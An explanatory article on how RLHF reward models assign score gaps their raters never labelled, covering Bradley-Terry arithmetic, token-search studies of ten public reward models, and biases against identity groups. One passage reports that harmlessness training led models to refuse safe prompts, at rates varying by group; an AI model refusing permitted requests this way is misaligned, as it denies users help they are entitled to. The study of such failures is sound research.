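# How reward models draw distinctions their human raters never made

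## How raters' choices become scores

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, a score for how good the answer is. The people who build language models train it on the judgements of raters (also called annotators), whom they pay or ask to judge model answers. Usually, a rater reads two answers to one prompt and picks the better one. The trained reward model then scores answers in place of the raters, and developers use its scores to train the policy, the language model that writes the answers users see. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts it among the important tools for deploying current machine learning systems.

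A rater's choice between two answers carries very little information, but a reward model trained on such choices gives precise-looking scores, such as 3.27 for one answer and 2.91 for another. It can score any answer, so it ranks answers that no rater compared, that raters called equal, or that raters disagreed about. An unlabelled distinction arises when the model systematically scores one kind of answer above another across many prompts, although no rater's label records any such preference. These distinctions are not wrong in themselves, because a reward model is meant to generalise beyond its labels, but people need to check case by case whether it generalised the way they intended. The arithmetic that turns choices into scores explains why a model may generalise as intended or in some other way.

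### From a choice to a trained policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method. Developers start with a language model already trained on good example answers. For each prompt, they draw two answers from the model, show both to a rater and record which one the rater chooses. Two answers to the same prompt, with the chosen one labeled, are called a preference pair.

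Raters compare pairs of answers rather than giving marks out of ten or writing good answers by hand. The usual reason, given in Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, is that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the training data as the aggregate preferences of many crowdworkers. This pooling matters because the reward model receives the prompt and the answers but no information about who chose between them.

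To make the reward model, developers take a language model, the base model, and attach a layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. What they still need is a rule that connects numbers to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also ranks sports teams and is a close relative of the Elo ratings in chess:

P(raters prefer A to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

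The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula depends only on the reward gap, the difference between the two scores. A gap of 0 means that 50% of raters prefer A, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Inverting the formula gives the gap as ln( p / (1 − p) ), the logarithm of the odds, where p is the fraction of raters who prefer A.

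Training adjusts the network so as to make the observed choices probable. For each preference pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −ln σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

When the chosen and rejected answers have the same score, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2, the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13, and training strongly raises its score relative to the rejected answer's.

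Developers then train the policy to produce answers with high scores, while a penalty holds it near the model it started from. The weight of the penalty is a number β. Rafailov and colleagues give the reason for having one at all: the reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it trained on, and a policy that wanders off will find places where the scores mean nothing. The best possible policy under this trade-off has an exact formula:

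π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives to the answer, and Z(x) rescales the probabilities for each prompt so that they sum to 1. Real training only approximates this formula. Under it, training multiplies the odds between any two answers to a prompt by exp(gap / β). A gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A score difference that looks negligible in the reward model can therefore determine which of two answers a user sees.

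*Direct Preference Optimization* skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the preference pairs. It uses the same loss, with a reward implicit in the policy's probabilities, so the gaps in the labels affect it too. Separate reward models are still in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, trains its policy against a publicly available reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and collects no new human labels. In such a case, the raters made their judgements earlier and elsewhere, about other answers.

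### What the labels leave undetermined

Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the gaps between those scores unchanged, so the reward model's predictions and loss don't change. The same holds for any constant c(x) that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding it doesn't change the best policy either, because the constant cancels against the normalizing term Z(x). Preference pairs therefore don't constrain how an answer to one prompt scores against an answer to a different prompt.

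Whether a constant added to every score for a prompt matters depends on how the scores are used. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists several uses besides training a policy. One is to draw many answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, which the constant doesn't affect. Another is to filter data. A filter that keeps every answer above some score compares answers across prompts, so the constant can change which ones it keeps. *Rufus-Air* reports that its reward model gave high positive scores to both answers in each pair in one public dataset, which also had by far the longest answers. Those scores could mean that both answers were good, or they could reflect a prompt constant or a preference for length. Nothing in the Bradley-Terry loss separates these explanations.

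One remedy is to fix the constant by convention. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, wanted to average the scores of several reward models, so they needed the scores to be comparable. They added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero, which selects one constant among the infinitely many that fit equally well. Another remedy, which adds information, is to have raters compare answers to different prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) recommend this in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, and find no inherent advantage in the usual restriction to a single prompt.

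Raters' choices also leave the relative scores of two kinds of answer to the same prompt undetermined when no chain of comparisons connects them. If raters compared A with B and B with C, the labels provide indirect evidence about A and C. If they compared only A with B and C with D, adding the same amount to the scores of A and B doesn't change the loss. Bong and Rinaldo (2021) state in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that if no comparison crosses between two groups, no amount of data will resolve the ranking between a member of one and a member of the other. A penalty on large scores still sets a gap between the groups by centring each on zero, but that gap is a product of the penalty.

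If raters choose A over B every time, no finite gap between the two scores is best, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows: 0.13 at a gap of 2, 0.018 at 4, 0.0003 at 8. The mathematician Lester Ford showed in 1957 that the scores have a finite and unique best fit, apart from a constant that can be added to all of them, if and only if a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) restates this condition. An undefeated answer breaks it because no chain of wins can lead to that answer. In practice the gap grows until training stops or some penalty halts it, so its size reflects the length of the training run at least as much as the raters' opinion.

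This case is more common than it sounds, because most datasets hold a single label for each pair, so every chosen answer is undefeated within its own pair. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains that fitting a single label pushes the model towards predicting that everyone would choose the same way. The gap between the two scores then grows without limit, and the policy overfits however heavy the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A working reward model avoids this because its network cannot set each score separately. It has to give similar answers similar scores, and a similar answer lost somewhere else in the data.

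### A refusal, an insult and a danger

Suppose a user asks for something unpleasant, and a model might refuse, give an answer that insults a group of people, or give information that could get somebody hurt. Raters compare the refusal with the insulting answer in 100 pairs and choose the refusal in 80. They compare the refusal with the dangerous answer in another 100 pairs and choose the refusal in 95, but they never compare the insulting answer with the dangerous one.

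Raters preferred the refusal to the insulting answer 80% of the time, so the refusal's score is higher by ln(80/20) = 1.39. They preferred it to the dangerous answer 95% of the time, which puts it ahead by ln(95/5) = 2.94. The insulting answer therefore scores 1.56 higher than the dangerous one, although no label compares the two. Given that gap, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 83% of raters would prefer the insulting answer to the dangerous one. Training a policy on these scores with β at 0.1 would multiply its odds of giving the insulting answer rather than the dangerous one by nearly six million.

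Sun and colleagues set out the assumptions under which the 83% is right. Every answer has a fixed true quality, which each rater perceives with a personal bias and chooses accordingly. The difference between a rater's biases on two answers follows a logistic distribution, with the same spread for every pair. Under these assumptions, 20 raters chose the insult over the refusal because that took only a modest bias, while only 5 chose the dangerous answer because that took a large one. The vote shares then measure how much worse each answer is, and one gap can legitimately be subtracted from the other. Weaker assumptions are enough to get the order of the answers right. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility as long as the noise is independent and has the same distribution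 for all answers, with only mild conditions on its shape.

Suppose instead that some raters miss the fault and choose at random. The insult is veiled, so 40 of the 100 raters miss it, while the other 60 all choose the refusal. That gives the refusal 60 + 20 = 80 votes. The danger is easier to spot, so only 10 raters miss it and the other 90 choose the refusal, which gives 90 + 5 = 95 votes. The votes, the gaps and the 83% are the same as before. But here the votes depend on how easy each fault was to notice, and they don't show which fault people think is worse.

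Or suppose the same hundred raters judge both sets and simply disagree, each with a firm ranking of all three answers. The two populations below would produce exactly the votes above.

| Ranking, best to worst | Raters in population 1 | Raters in population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, insult, danger | 80 | 0 |
| Refusal, danger, insult | 0 | 80 |
| Insult, refusal, danger | 15 | 15 |
| Insult, danger, refusal | 5 | 0 |
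| Danger, insult, refusal | 0 | 5 |

All hundred raters in population 1 prefer the insult to the danger, but only 15 do in population 2. The labels are compatible with any share from 15% to 100%, and the Bradley-Terry model returns 83% because of the shape of its curve. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the theory, cites a more general result: when raters differ, finite data on choices between pairs is not enough to identify the underlying mix of preferences, and rankings of three or more answers are needed.

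Scores also depend on who did the rating. If the insult pairs went to people who like rough humour and the danger pairs went to nurses, 80 and 95 describe two different groups, and the difference between them doesn't measure anything in particular. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects raters' choices but never reaches the reward model. In their example, an assistant helps school students with college applications. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model gives that information a lower score. If 80% of users are well off and lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 100, the average effect is a gain of 19.2 units. Yet the votes run four to one against including it, and the fitted gap is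 again ln 4, in the wrong direction. They prove that, in general, a reward model fitted to mixed raters orders answers by how often each one wins against the others on average, a voting rule known as the Borda count. That rule gives little weight to a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that this can also be a protection, since a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly would be dangerous too.

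Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested real data from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. Raters chose the more helpful answer in one half of the dataset and the less harmful answer in the other. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then used them to score pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25.1% for the combined model. The combined model in effect sets how much helpfulness makes up for a given amount of harm, although neither set of instructions asked raters to decide that.

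Even when raters are unanimous and clear-headed, their choices don't show how much better one answer is than another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare fixing an obvious spelling mistake in an answer with removing dangerous medical advice from one. Raters would prefer the corrected answer nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large. A vote share measures how widely people agree on which answer is better, and it reflects importance only to the extent that people agree more when more is at stake. They often do, presumably including for many dangers, so the 83% guess has some basis.

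### Why nobody can do without the guess

Reward models can't rely only on the comparisons raters made. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with the chatbot leaderboard, where the Bradley-Terry model works as its inventors intended. Users there had compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times, so each model had been in over 26,000 comparisons on average. A reward modelling dataset typically has N answers and N/2 comparisons. Each answer appears once, beside one other, so no chain of comparisons links one pair to another. The theoretical minimum for estimating N separate scores grows in proportion to N log N comparisons, and these datasets don't come near it. Even enough comparisons wouldn't solve the problem, because a policy in training keeps writing new answers that also need scores.

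So the score must come from features of the answer. Statisticians had extended the Bradley-Terry model to use features by 1973. Sports analysts use the same method to predict a new team's strength from its line-up or funding before it has played a match. A reward model takes its features from a language model's internal representation of the text. "Refusal" and "insult" in the worked example are such features. The hundred comparisons can be combined only because the network represents differently worded refusals as similar. Sun and colleagues prove that, if true quality varies smoothly with such features, the predicted preferences approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. This is a good argument for extrapolation, and anyone who uses a reward model has to accept some version of it.

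But the guarantee concerns average error over pairs like those in the training data, and a pair that sets the insult against the danger is not like those. Many different scorings fit the labels equally well but disagree on pairs unlike the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models that were almost equally accurate on held-out preference pairs. When two of them built on different base models scored the same 16 new answers, they ranked different answers first more than half the time. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) makes the same point about policies, arguing that where the reward is underspecified, the behaviour that ends up rewarded depends on the training data and on the model's inductive biases, meaning the patterns it learns most readily.

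### How a distinction goes missing, and what people turn out to think

A distinction can be missing from the labels because raters never compared the two types of answer, as with the insult and the danger. The data are so sparse that raters probably never compared most possible pairs of answer types.

Raters may also compare two responses without establishing a preference between them, because they call the two equal or because their votes split. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, an early study in which people judged short clips of video games, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) let raters declare a tie. They entered each tie in the loss as half a win for each side, which makes the loss lowest when both clips receive the same score. They discarded a pair if the rater said the clips could not be compared. But fifty raters who choose A and fifty who choose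 B produce the same loss as a hundred ties, so the training procedure does not distinguish indifference from disagreement. Many datasets don't allow ties. The scale that Anthropic used for its early Claude models had eight points and no middle, so a rater with no preference had to choose a side. How reward models handle tied and split pairs can be measured, and *RewardBench 2* includes a test with questions that have several equally right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

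Finally, raters may have had a clear view that the form didn't let them express, or that the developers discarded. Lambert notes that nearly everyone who collects graded judgements, such as "much better" or "slightly better", reduces them to chosen and rejected before training. To keep the strength of each preference, Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They collected over 25,000 such judgements, which took perhaps 6 to 10% longer than plain choices. One pair from the high end, valued at 6.34, contained an explanation of common data structures and an answer that was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In a pair from the low end, valued at 0.13, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly and one was a little more formal. An ordinary preference dataset would store each of these as one win. A model trained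 on the payments predicted new payments with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain choices. Some of that improvement was expected, because the first model was trained on the same quantity it had to predict, but the result does show that the payments were more than noise.

None of this shows whether the gap in the finished reward model is a good one. To find out, somebody has to ask people again, ideally using targeted pairs, in which two answers differ in one quality and are otherwise about equal. Here, people would compare the insult and the danger directly for the first time.

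People may agree with the reward model, disagree with it, or have no settled view. If about 83 in 100 prefer the insult to the danger, the model has correctly inferred a preference absent from its labels, and the missing label did no harm. If people disagree, as population 2 would, the gap is an error that new labels can correct. If they have no settled view, the same person may choose differently on another day or when the question is reworded. This differs from a population with firm but opposing opinions, even if both split fifty-fifty. Where there is no settled view, the gap is neither right nor wrong about what people want, and more votes of the same kind won't change that. The gap will still change the policy's odds of giving one response over the other by a factor of exp(gap / β), unless the developers decide what the gap should be.

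## Ten reward models scored on every word they know

The refusal, the insult and the danger were three invented examples. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for the gaps in real reward models using exhaustive token search. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The researchers gave a reward model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", supplied every token in its vocabulary in turn as the answer, and sorted the answers by score. The search takes about 128,000 scores for a reward model built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for one built on Google's Gemma 2.

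Sorting 128,000 answers puts about 8 billion pairs in order, and preference datasets are far smaller. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of 81,973 pairs, with answers averaging 527 tokens. Three of the ten models that Christian and colleagues studied were trained on slightly different versions of it. Raters probably never judged whether "freedom" is a better complete answer than "love", let alone whether either is better than an emoji or a fragment of code, and the vocabularies contain many of both. Almost every difference in score between answers on the sorted list is therefore extrapolated.

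The search stops at one token because Llama 3 has 16 billion possible two-token answers. Christian and colleagues also tried the more usual approach of looking at the words a finished language model is most likely to produce. Words such as "The" and "A" crowded the top of many of those lists, and the reward models' lists were cleaner.

### Love, mostly

In January 2025, nine of the ten models ranked in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. The tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Small or academic developers built all ten, since no major laboratory had released a reward model. The table gives each model's three highest-scoring answers, counting variants that differ only in capitalization or spacing as one word.

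| Developer | Reward model | Highest-scoring answers |
|---|---|---|
| nicolinho | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | love, joy, potential |
| Skywork | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | love, joy, happiness |
| Skywork | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | love, life, joy |
| Skywork | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | life, love, disputed |
| nicolinho | QRM-Llama3.1-8B | love, life, happiness |
| LxzGordon | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | love, life, happiness |
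| Ray2333 | GRM-Llama3-8B | love, a marker that ends the text, subjective |
| Ray2333 | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | freedom, love, life |
| RLHFlow | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | love, happiness, life |
| Ray2333 | GRM-Gemma2-2B | love, felicity, sonder |

"Love" ranks first on eight of the ten lists, but the models differ elsewhere, even when they come from the same developer. Ray2333's two smallest models, GRM-Gemma2-2B and GRM-Llama3.2-3B, have different top words, "love" for one and "freedom" for the other, and their base models play a part in this difference. Their lowest-scoring words differ more. GRM-Gemma2-2B gave its lowest scores to words for violence and atrocity, profanities and slurs. GRM-Llama3.2-3B gave its lowest score, −11.43, to ".assertFalse", a fragment of programming code, and similar fragments fill most of the places just above it. Christian and colleagues interpret the first pattern as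 a trace of harmlessness training and the second as a trace of helpfulness training. However, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a follow-up by the same group (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), reports that the developer trained both models on the same preference data, which makes that interpretation harder to support.

A single model's list can contain distinctions that hardly anyone would defend. GRM-Llama3.2-3B gives "freedom" 3.36, "LOVE" 3.25 and "love" 2.28. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores imply that 75% of raters would prefer "freedom" to "love", which may be true of some group of people. They also imply that 72% would prefer "LOVE" to "love", though the two differ only in capitalization.

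Christian and colleagues measured disagreement over whole rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Every pair of models had a positive τ. On a list of 7,530 named things, the average τ between two models was 0.55, so two models ordered roughly 22% of pairs differently on average. Models that were close together on RewardBench tended to agree more, and sharing a base model increased agreement slightly. Together, these two factors account for 80% of the variation in agreement on the one-word answers.

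The models agreed less than their overlapping training data might suggest. ArmoRM, one of the ten, supplied the labels for about 73% of the pairs in the Skywork set. GPT-4 labelled another 10%, and people labelled only 17%. Ray2333's models were also trained partly on the Skywork data. So for several of the ten, another reward model supplied most of the labels in at least one stage of training, and ArmoRM's quirks could have been passed on through its labels. Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often scored answers from a small Llama model above those from much larger ones, so they subtracted a fixed amount from the small model's scores when choosing which pairs to keep.

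### Fine distinctions at the top, coarse ones at the bottom

In every model, most tokens score low and a few score far above the rest. The 22 highest-scoring tokens of GRM-Llama3.2-3B span 1.20 points, while its 22 lowest span 0.75. Near the bottom of GRM-Gemma2-2B's list, "pathologist" scores −9.25 and "murderers" scores −9.50. If the formula holds for that gap, only 56% of raters would prefer pathologists to murderers as the greatest thing ever.

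Christian and colleagues checked the pattern with AFINN-111, a list of words that human experts rated from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The models scored positive words higher, as expected for this prompt. In eight of the ten models, scores also rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. The same was true of nine models when the prompt used "best" instead of "greatest".

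When the researchers instead asked for the worst thing ever, negative words received the higher scores. On average, the models also separated negative words more finely than positive ones, although only five of the ten did so individually. The researchers compare this to a framing effect in people. Someone choosing between an exciting but expensive holiday and a dull, easy one tends to pick the exciting one both when asked which to take, because it has more good features, and when asked which to cancel, because it has more bad ones.

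Much of this could simply be because there is little reason to rank wrong answers finely. "Murderers" and "pathologist" are both wrong answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, and a different question would make other answers wrong. Either way, the coarseness could matter for safety, since harmful answers are presumably among the low-scoring ones. Christian and colleagues suspect that developers make it worse by asking raters which answer is better and never which is worse. With two answers to compare, the questions sound equivalent, and they are equivalent under the loss. Asking which is worse could therefore help only if it led raters to notice different things, as it did with the holidays. Nobody in this study trained a model on "which is worse" labels to test this.

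Although the "best" and "worst" prompts asked for opposites, many tokens, including code fragments, scored low on both. A few scored high on both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The high scores for "depends" look like a preference for hedging, which many people might share.

Words that are more common in English also scored higher. This held in all ten models for the "best" prompt, eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, so the researchers repeated the analysis while holding sentiment constant. The effect then remained in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Sentiment therefore seems to explain much of the effect for the positive prompts. The rest may come from the base model, which was trained earlier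 to predict likely words. The researchers suggest that this effect could help explain why chatbots write so generically, but they did not train a policy to test this.

### What the visitors to a website preferred

To find out whether people would rank the words differently, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two subjects from Wikipedia, with pictures, and asks "Which do you rank higher?" Visitors can skip a pair or ask for more context, and the site turns their votes into Elo ratings. By January 2025, 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million comparisons among 7,530 subjects, an average of 479 per subject, although the rapper Mac Miller had appeared in only 6. The researchers had the ten models score the same subjects as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

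The average τ between a model and the voters was 0.29, ranging from 0.22 to 0.39. This means a typical model and the voters put about 65% of pairs in the same order. Two models agree on about 78%, and chance would give 50%. Within the voters' top 100 subjects τ was 0.19, and within their bottom 100 it was 0.08, which is close to no agreement. Voters ranked the Holocaust last, while most of the models ranked it substantially higher.

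| Subject | Voters' rank | Average rank among the models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Gravity | 7 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Technology | 47.5 | 633.5 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Black people | about 203 | 6,591 |

The models scored feelings highly, and five of them ranked "Unconditional love" first. GRM-Llama3-8B ranked "Sports bra" first, and ArmoRM ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first. Christian and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on text fails to capture something about living in a body, such as the value of breathing, which voters ranked around 16th and the models around 321st.

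The visitors and the models were answering different questions. A visitor might rank gravity above hope because nothing would exist without it, yet still find it a strange answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. The visitors also saw pictures, which the models did not. They were volunteers, and the researchers had no individual data on them, so they may differ from the general public and from the raters whose choices trained the models. The τ of 0.29 shows that the models' scores for these subjects are a poor guide to what these visitors prefer, but it doesn't measure how wrong the models are. The largest differences are good places to start asking people more carefully.

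### Words for groups of people

The voters ranked "Black people" in the top 3% of subjects, while the models on average ranked the phrase in the bottom 13%. Similarly, in the one-word search, GRM-Llama3.2-3B scored "homosexuals" at −11.31, lower than everything else in its vocabulary except ".assertFalse". GRM-Gemma2-2B scored a word for Black people among its twenty or so lowest, along with "killers" and "rapist". Christian and colleagues call this a systematic devaluation of identity groups and worry that language models trained on such scores will learn it.

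The study's lists suggest that the low scores for minority groups have at least two causes. The researchers added each token's score for "best thing" to its score for "worst thing" to find words that a model scores low as answers to both questions. For GRM-Gemma2-2B, the bottom of that list has words for Jews, Africans, Asians, Hispanics, Palestinians and gay people, but also "Germans" and "whites". ArmoRM's lowest answers to the "greatest thing" prompt include "Democrats" and "Republicans", next to "terrorists". Part of the pattern therefore looks like a general penalty for naming any group of people as the best or worst thing in the world. Many people would endorse that, and nearly everyone would want "Jews" to score badly as an answer to the "worst thing" question. They would be much less likely to endorse a larger penalty for some groups than for others. The study gives striking examples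 of low scores for minorities but doesn't systematically compare groups.

Christian and colleagues suggest harmlessness training as a possible cause. If words for minorities appear mostly in unsafe or rejected answers, a reward model may learn to give lower scores to the words themselves. Earlier hate-speech detectors had a similar flaw, flagging harmless sentences because they contained "Muslim" or "mosque". The explanation is a sensible guess, but the researchers note that poor documentation makes it hard to trace a model's behaviour to particular training choices.

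A first test would be to count how often words for each group appear in rejected answers compared with chosen ones. Counts from the prompts would be less useful, because both answers in a pair share the prompt. A second test would be to train three reward models from the same base model and dataset: one on everything, one without the safety pairs, and one without the pairs that mention identity groups. Exhaustive token search on all three would show whether the low scores go away. The Skywork data would suit this test because they are public and only 6,709 of the pairs come from a safety collection, in which the label favours refusing harmful prompts and complying with harmless ones. If the low scores remained without those pairs, the other labels or the base model would be the more likely cause.

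Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, ran a similar experiment on policies. They found that prompts in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF mention "Muslim" and "Jewish" more often than those in the helpfulness half, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpfulness half. They then used direct preference optimization to train three older language models, chosen because they lacked extensive safety training, on three versions of the data.

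| Share of safe prompts refused | Helpfulness data only | All the data | All the data, minus prompts with identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |

Harmlessness data clearly caused the refusals, and the refusal rate varied by group. When Chehbouni and colleagues put different groups into the same safe questions about discrimination, GPT-2 trained on all the data refused 92% of the time for African Americans and 20% for older people. Removing the prompts with identity terms from the training data lowered the refusal rate for almost every group they tested. But that version of GPT-2 also refused fewer unsafe prompts, 49% instead of 61%, so some of the improvement could be a general drop in refusals. Removing an equal number of random pairs for comparison would have shown how much. The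 experiment makes the harmlessness explanation more believable for the ten reward models, but nobody has yet tried it on them.

### Is one word enough?

One objection to this test is that one-word answers are very different from anything these models trained on. People rarely use a language model to get single tokens, and the answers in the Skywork data run to hundreds. If the objection is right, we learn little from how a model scores ".assertFalse" as the greatest thing ever. The prompt does ask for one word, so "love" and "freedom" are at least proper answers to it. But code tokens are not, and a preference between two words may not carry over to two paragraphs.

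Christian and colleagues also searched for longer answers. They adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm other researchers invented to find text that tricks language models into misbehaving. It starts with a string, such as a row of x's, and repeatedly uses the reward model's gradient to propose swapping one token for another, keeping the length fixed. The search can look for either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring string.

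Several patterns from the one-word search recurred. Code did badly on every prompt, hedging did well, and "Jews" appeared in the lowest two-token strings for both the greatest and the worst thing ever, each time next to a fragment of code. For "What is the best thing ever?", one search ended at "authentic Love", surrounded by incoherent text such as "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", with a score of 9.68. The search also found a large preference that the one-word search had missed. "LOVE" on its own scores about 4.6 in this model, but it scores 9.0 between the double asterisks that mark bold type. With a gap that size, the model predicts that about 99 raters in 100 would choose the bold version.

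The reply helps only partly. The researchers ran these searches on one model, GRM-Gemma2-2B, and the method isn't guaranteed to find the highest- or lowest-scoring string. Different starting strings led to different results. They did not use longer answers to repeat the framing tests or the comparison with human votes, and they call the search a proof of concept. A bigger problem is that the strings it finds are even less like real answers than single words are. In the follow-up study, Christian and colleagues widened the one-word test from 3 prompts to 54 and got consistent results, which addresses the worry that one phrasing was a fluke. They still describe the evidence about longer answers as preliminary. Testing ordinary answers, written in targeted pairs, would settle more than either kind of search.

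There is some evidence of that more ordinary kind for identity groups. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a test in which the answer stays the same and only the race or gender in the prompt changes. The reward model scored the same answers about 0.24 higher, on average, under prompts with "white" or "male". The difference varied somewhat between answers. Switching from the Black version of a prompt to the white version raised scores by 0.33 for answers written for the white version and by 0.15 for answers written for the Black version. The reward model thus gave a small bonus to answers written for the group in the prompt. Unlike a constant difference between prompts, this bonus affects the policy, because training then rewards the policy for answering different groups differently.

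## Same ratings, different base models

Ray2333's two smallest reward models shared preference data but had different base models. The one built on Gemma 2 ranked "love" first, and the one built on Llama 3.2 ranked "freedom" first. The shared data can't explain this difference. Christian and colleagues designed their follow-up study to test whether it held for other words and models, and whether more labels would remove it.

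### Words of agency and words of communion

The difference between "freedom" and "love" fits the distinction psychologists draw between agency and communion. Agency covers concerns about a person's own goals, such as success and ability, while communion covers concerns about relationships, such as friendship and family. Researchers have compiled a dictionary of words for each, building on studies that found recommendation letters describe women as more communal and less agentic than men.

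The dictionary lists word stems, and Christian and colleagues completed them by hand because a program completing "win" would have added "winter" and "wing" to the agency words. They then had the same ten reward models score the nouns as answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with wordings that ranged from "the greatest thing ever" to "the most good thing of all time". Four of the models were built on Gemma 2 and six on a version of Llama 3.

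When prompted for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed when the prompt was for the worst thing. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, was 0.40 to 0.43. At 0.4, if both groups follow a bell curve, a random draw from the higher group is higher than a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

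Communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens in both model families, but by less in the Llama-based models. The Gemma-based models had on average 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The difference in how the models ranked agency and communion words looks like a difference in values because it reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing. Christian and colleagues also used a dictionary of moral words, and found that Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Of these differences, only the one for care reversed in the same way. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference kept the same direction when the prompts asked for the worst thing. A model that gives authority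 words relatively high scores as answers to both questions may just score such words highly whatever the question.

Comparing the ten public models can't identify the cause of their differences, because they come from five developers who used different data and training methods. They also differ in size. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based one has more than 8 billion.

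### The same gap in the base models' word probabilities

A base model already orders words before anyone turns it into a reward model, because it gives every possible next token a probability. Christian and colleagues gave their prompts to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and recorded the probabilities of 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. The probabilities showed the agency and communion pattern, including the reversal. The pattern appeared in both the pretrained models and the instruction-tuned versions, which the companies had trained to follow requests. The difference therefore existed before the reward models' developers used any preference data.

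To see which words separate the two base models most, the researchers took the formula for the best possible policy and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · ln( π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x) ) + c(x)

where π₁ is the starting model, π₂ is the trained one and c(x) depends only on the prompt. The calculation works for almost any two models, even if nobody ever trained one into the other. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, and words that Llama makes more probable get the higher rewards.

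Used raw, the ratio picks out junk. Suppose Gemma gives some code fragment a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a billion. The logarithm of that ratio is 6.9, although neither model would ever write the fragment. A word that goes from 10% to 40%, which any user would notice, gets only 1.39. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the token's average probability in the two models:

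score = ½ (p + q) · (ln q − ln p)

Here p is the token's probability in the first model and q is its probability in the second. The word now scores 0.35 and the fragment about 0.000000003. To check the score, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer their prompts with ten words such as "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty", then compared how well eight candidate scores recovered those words. This score and one other did best, and they chose this one because swapping the two models reverses the order of its list.

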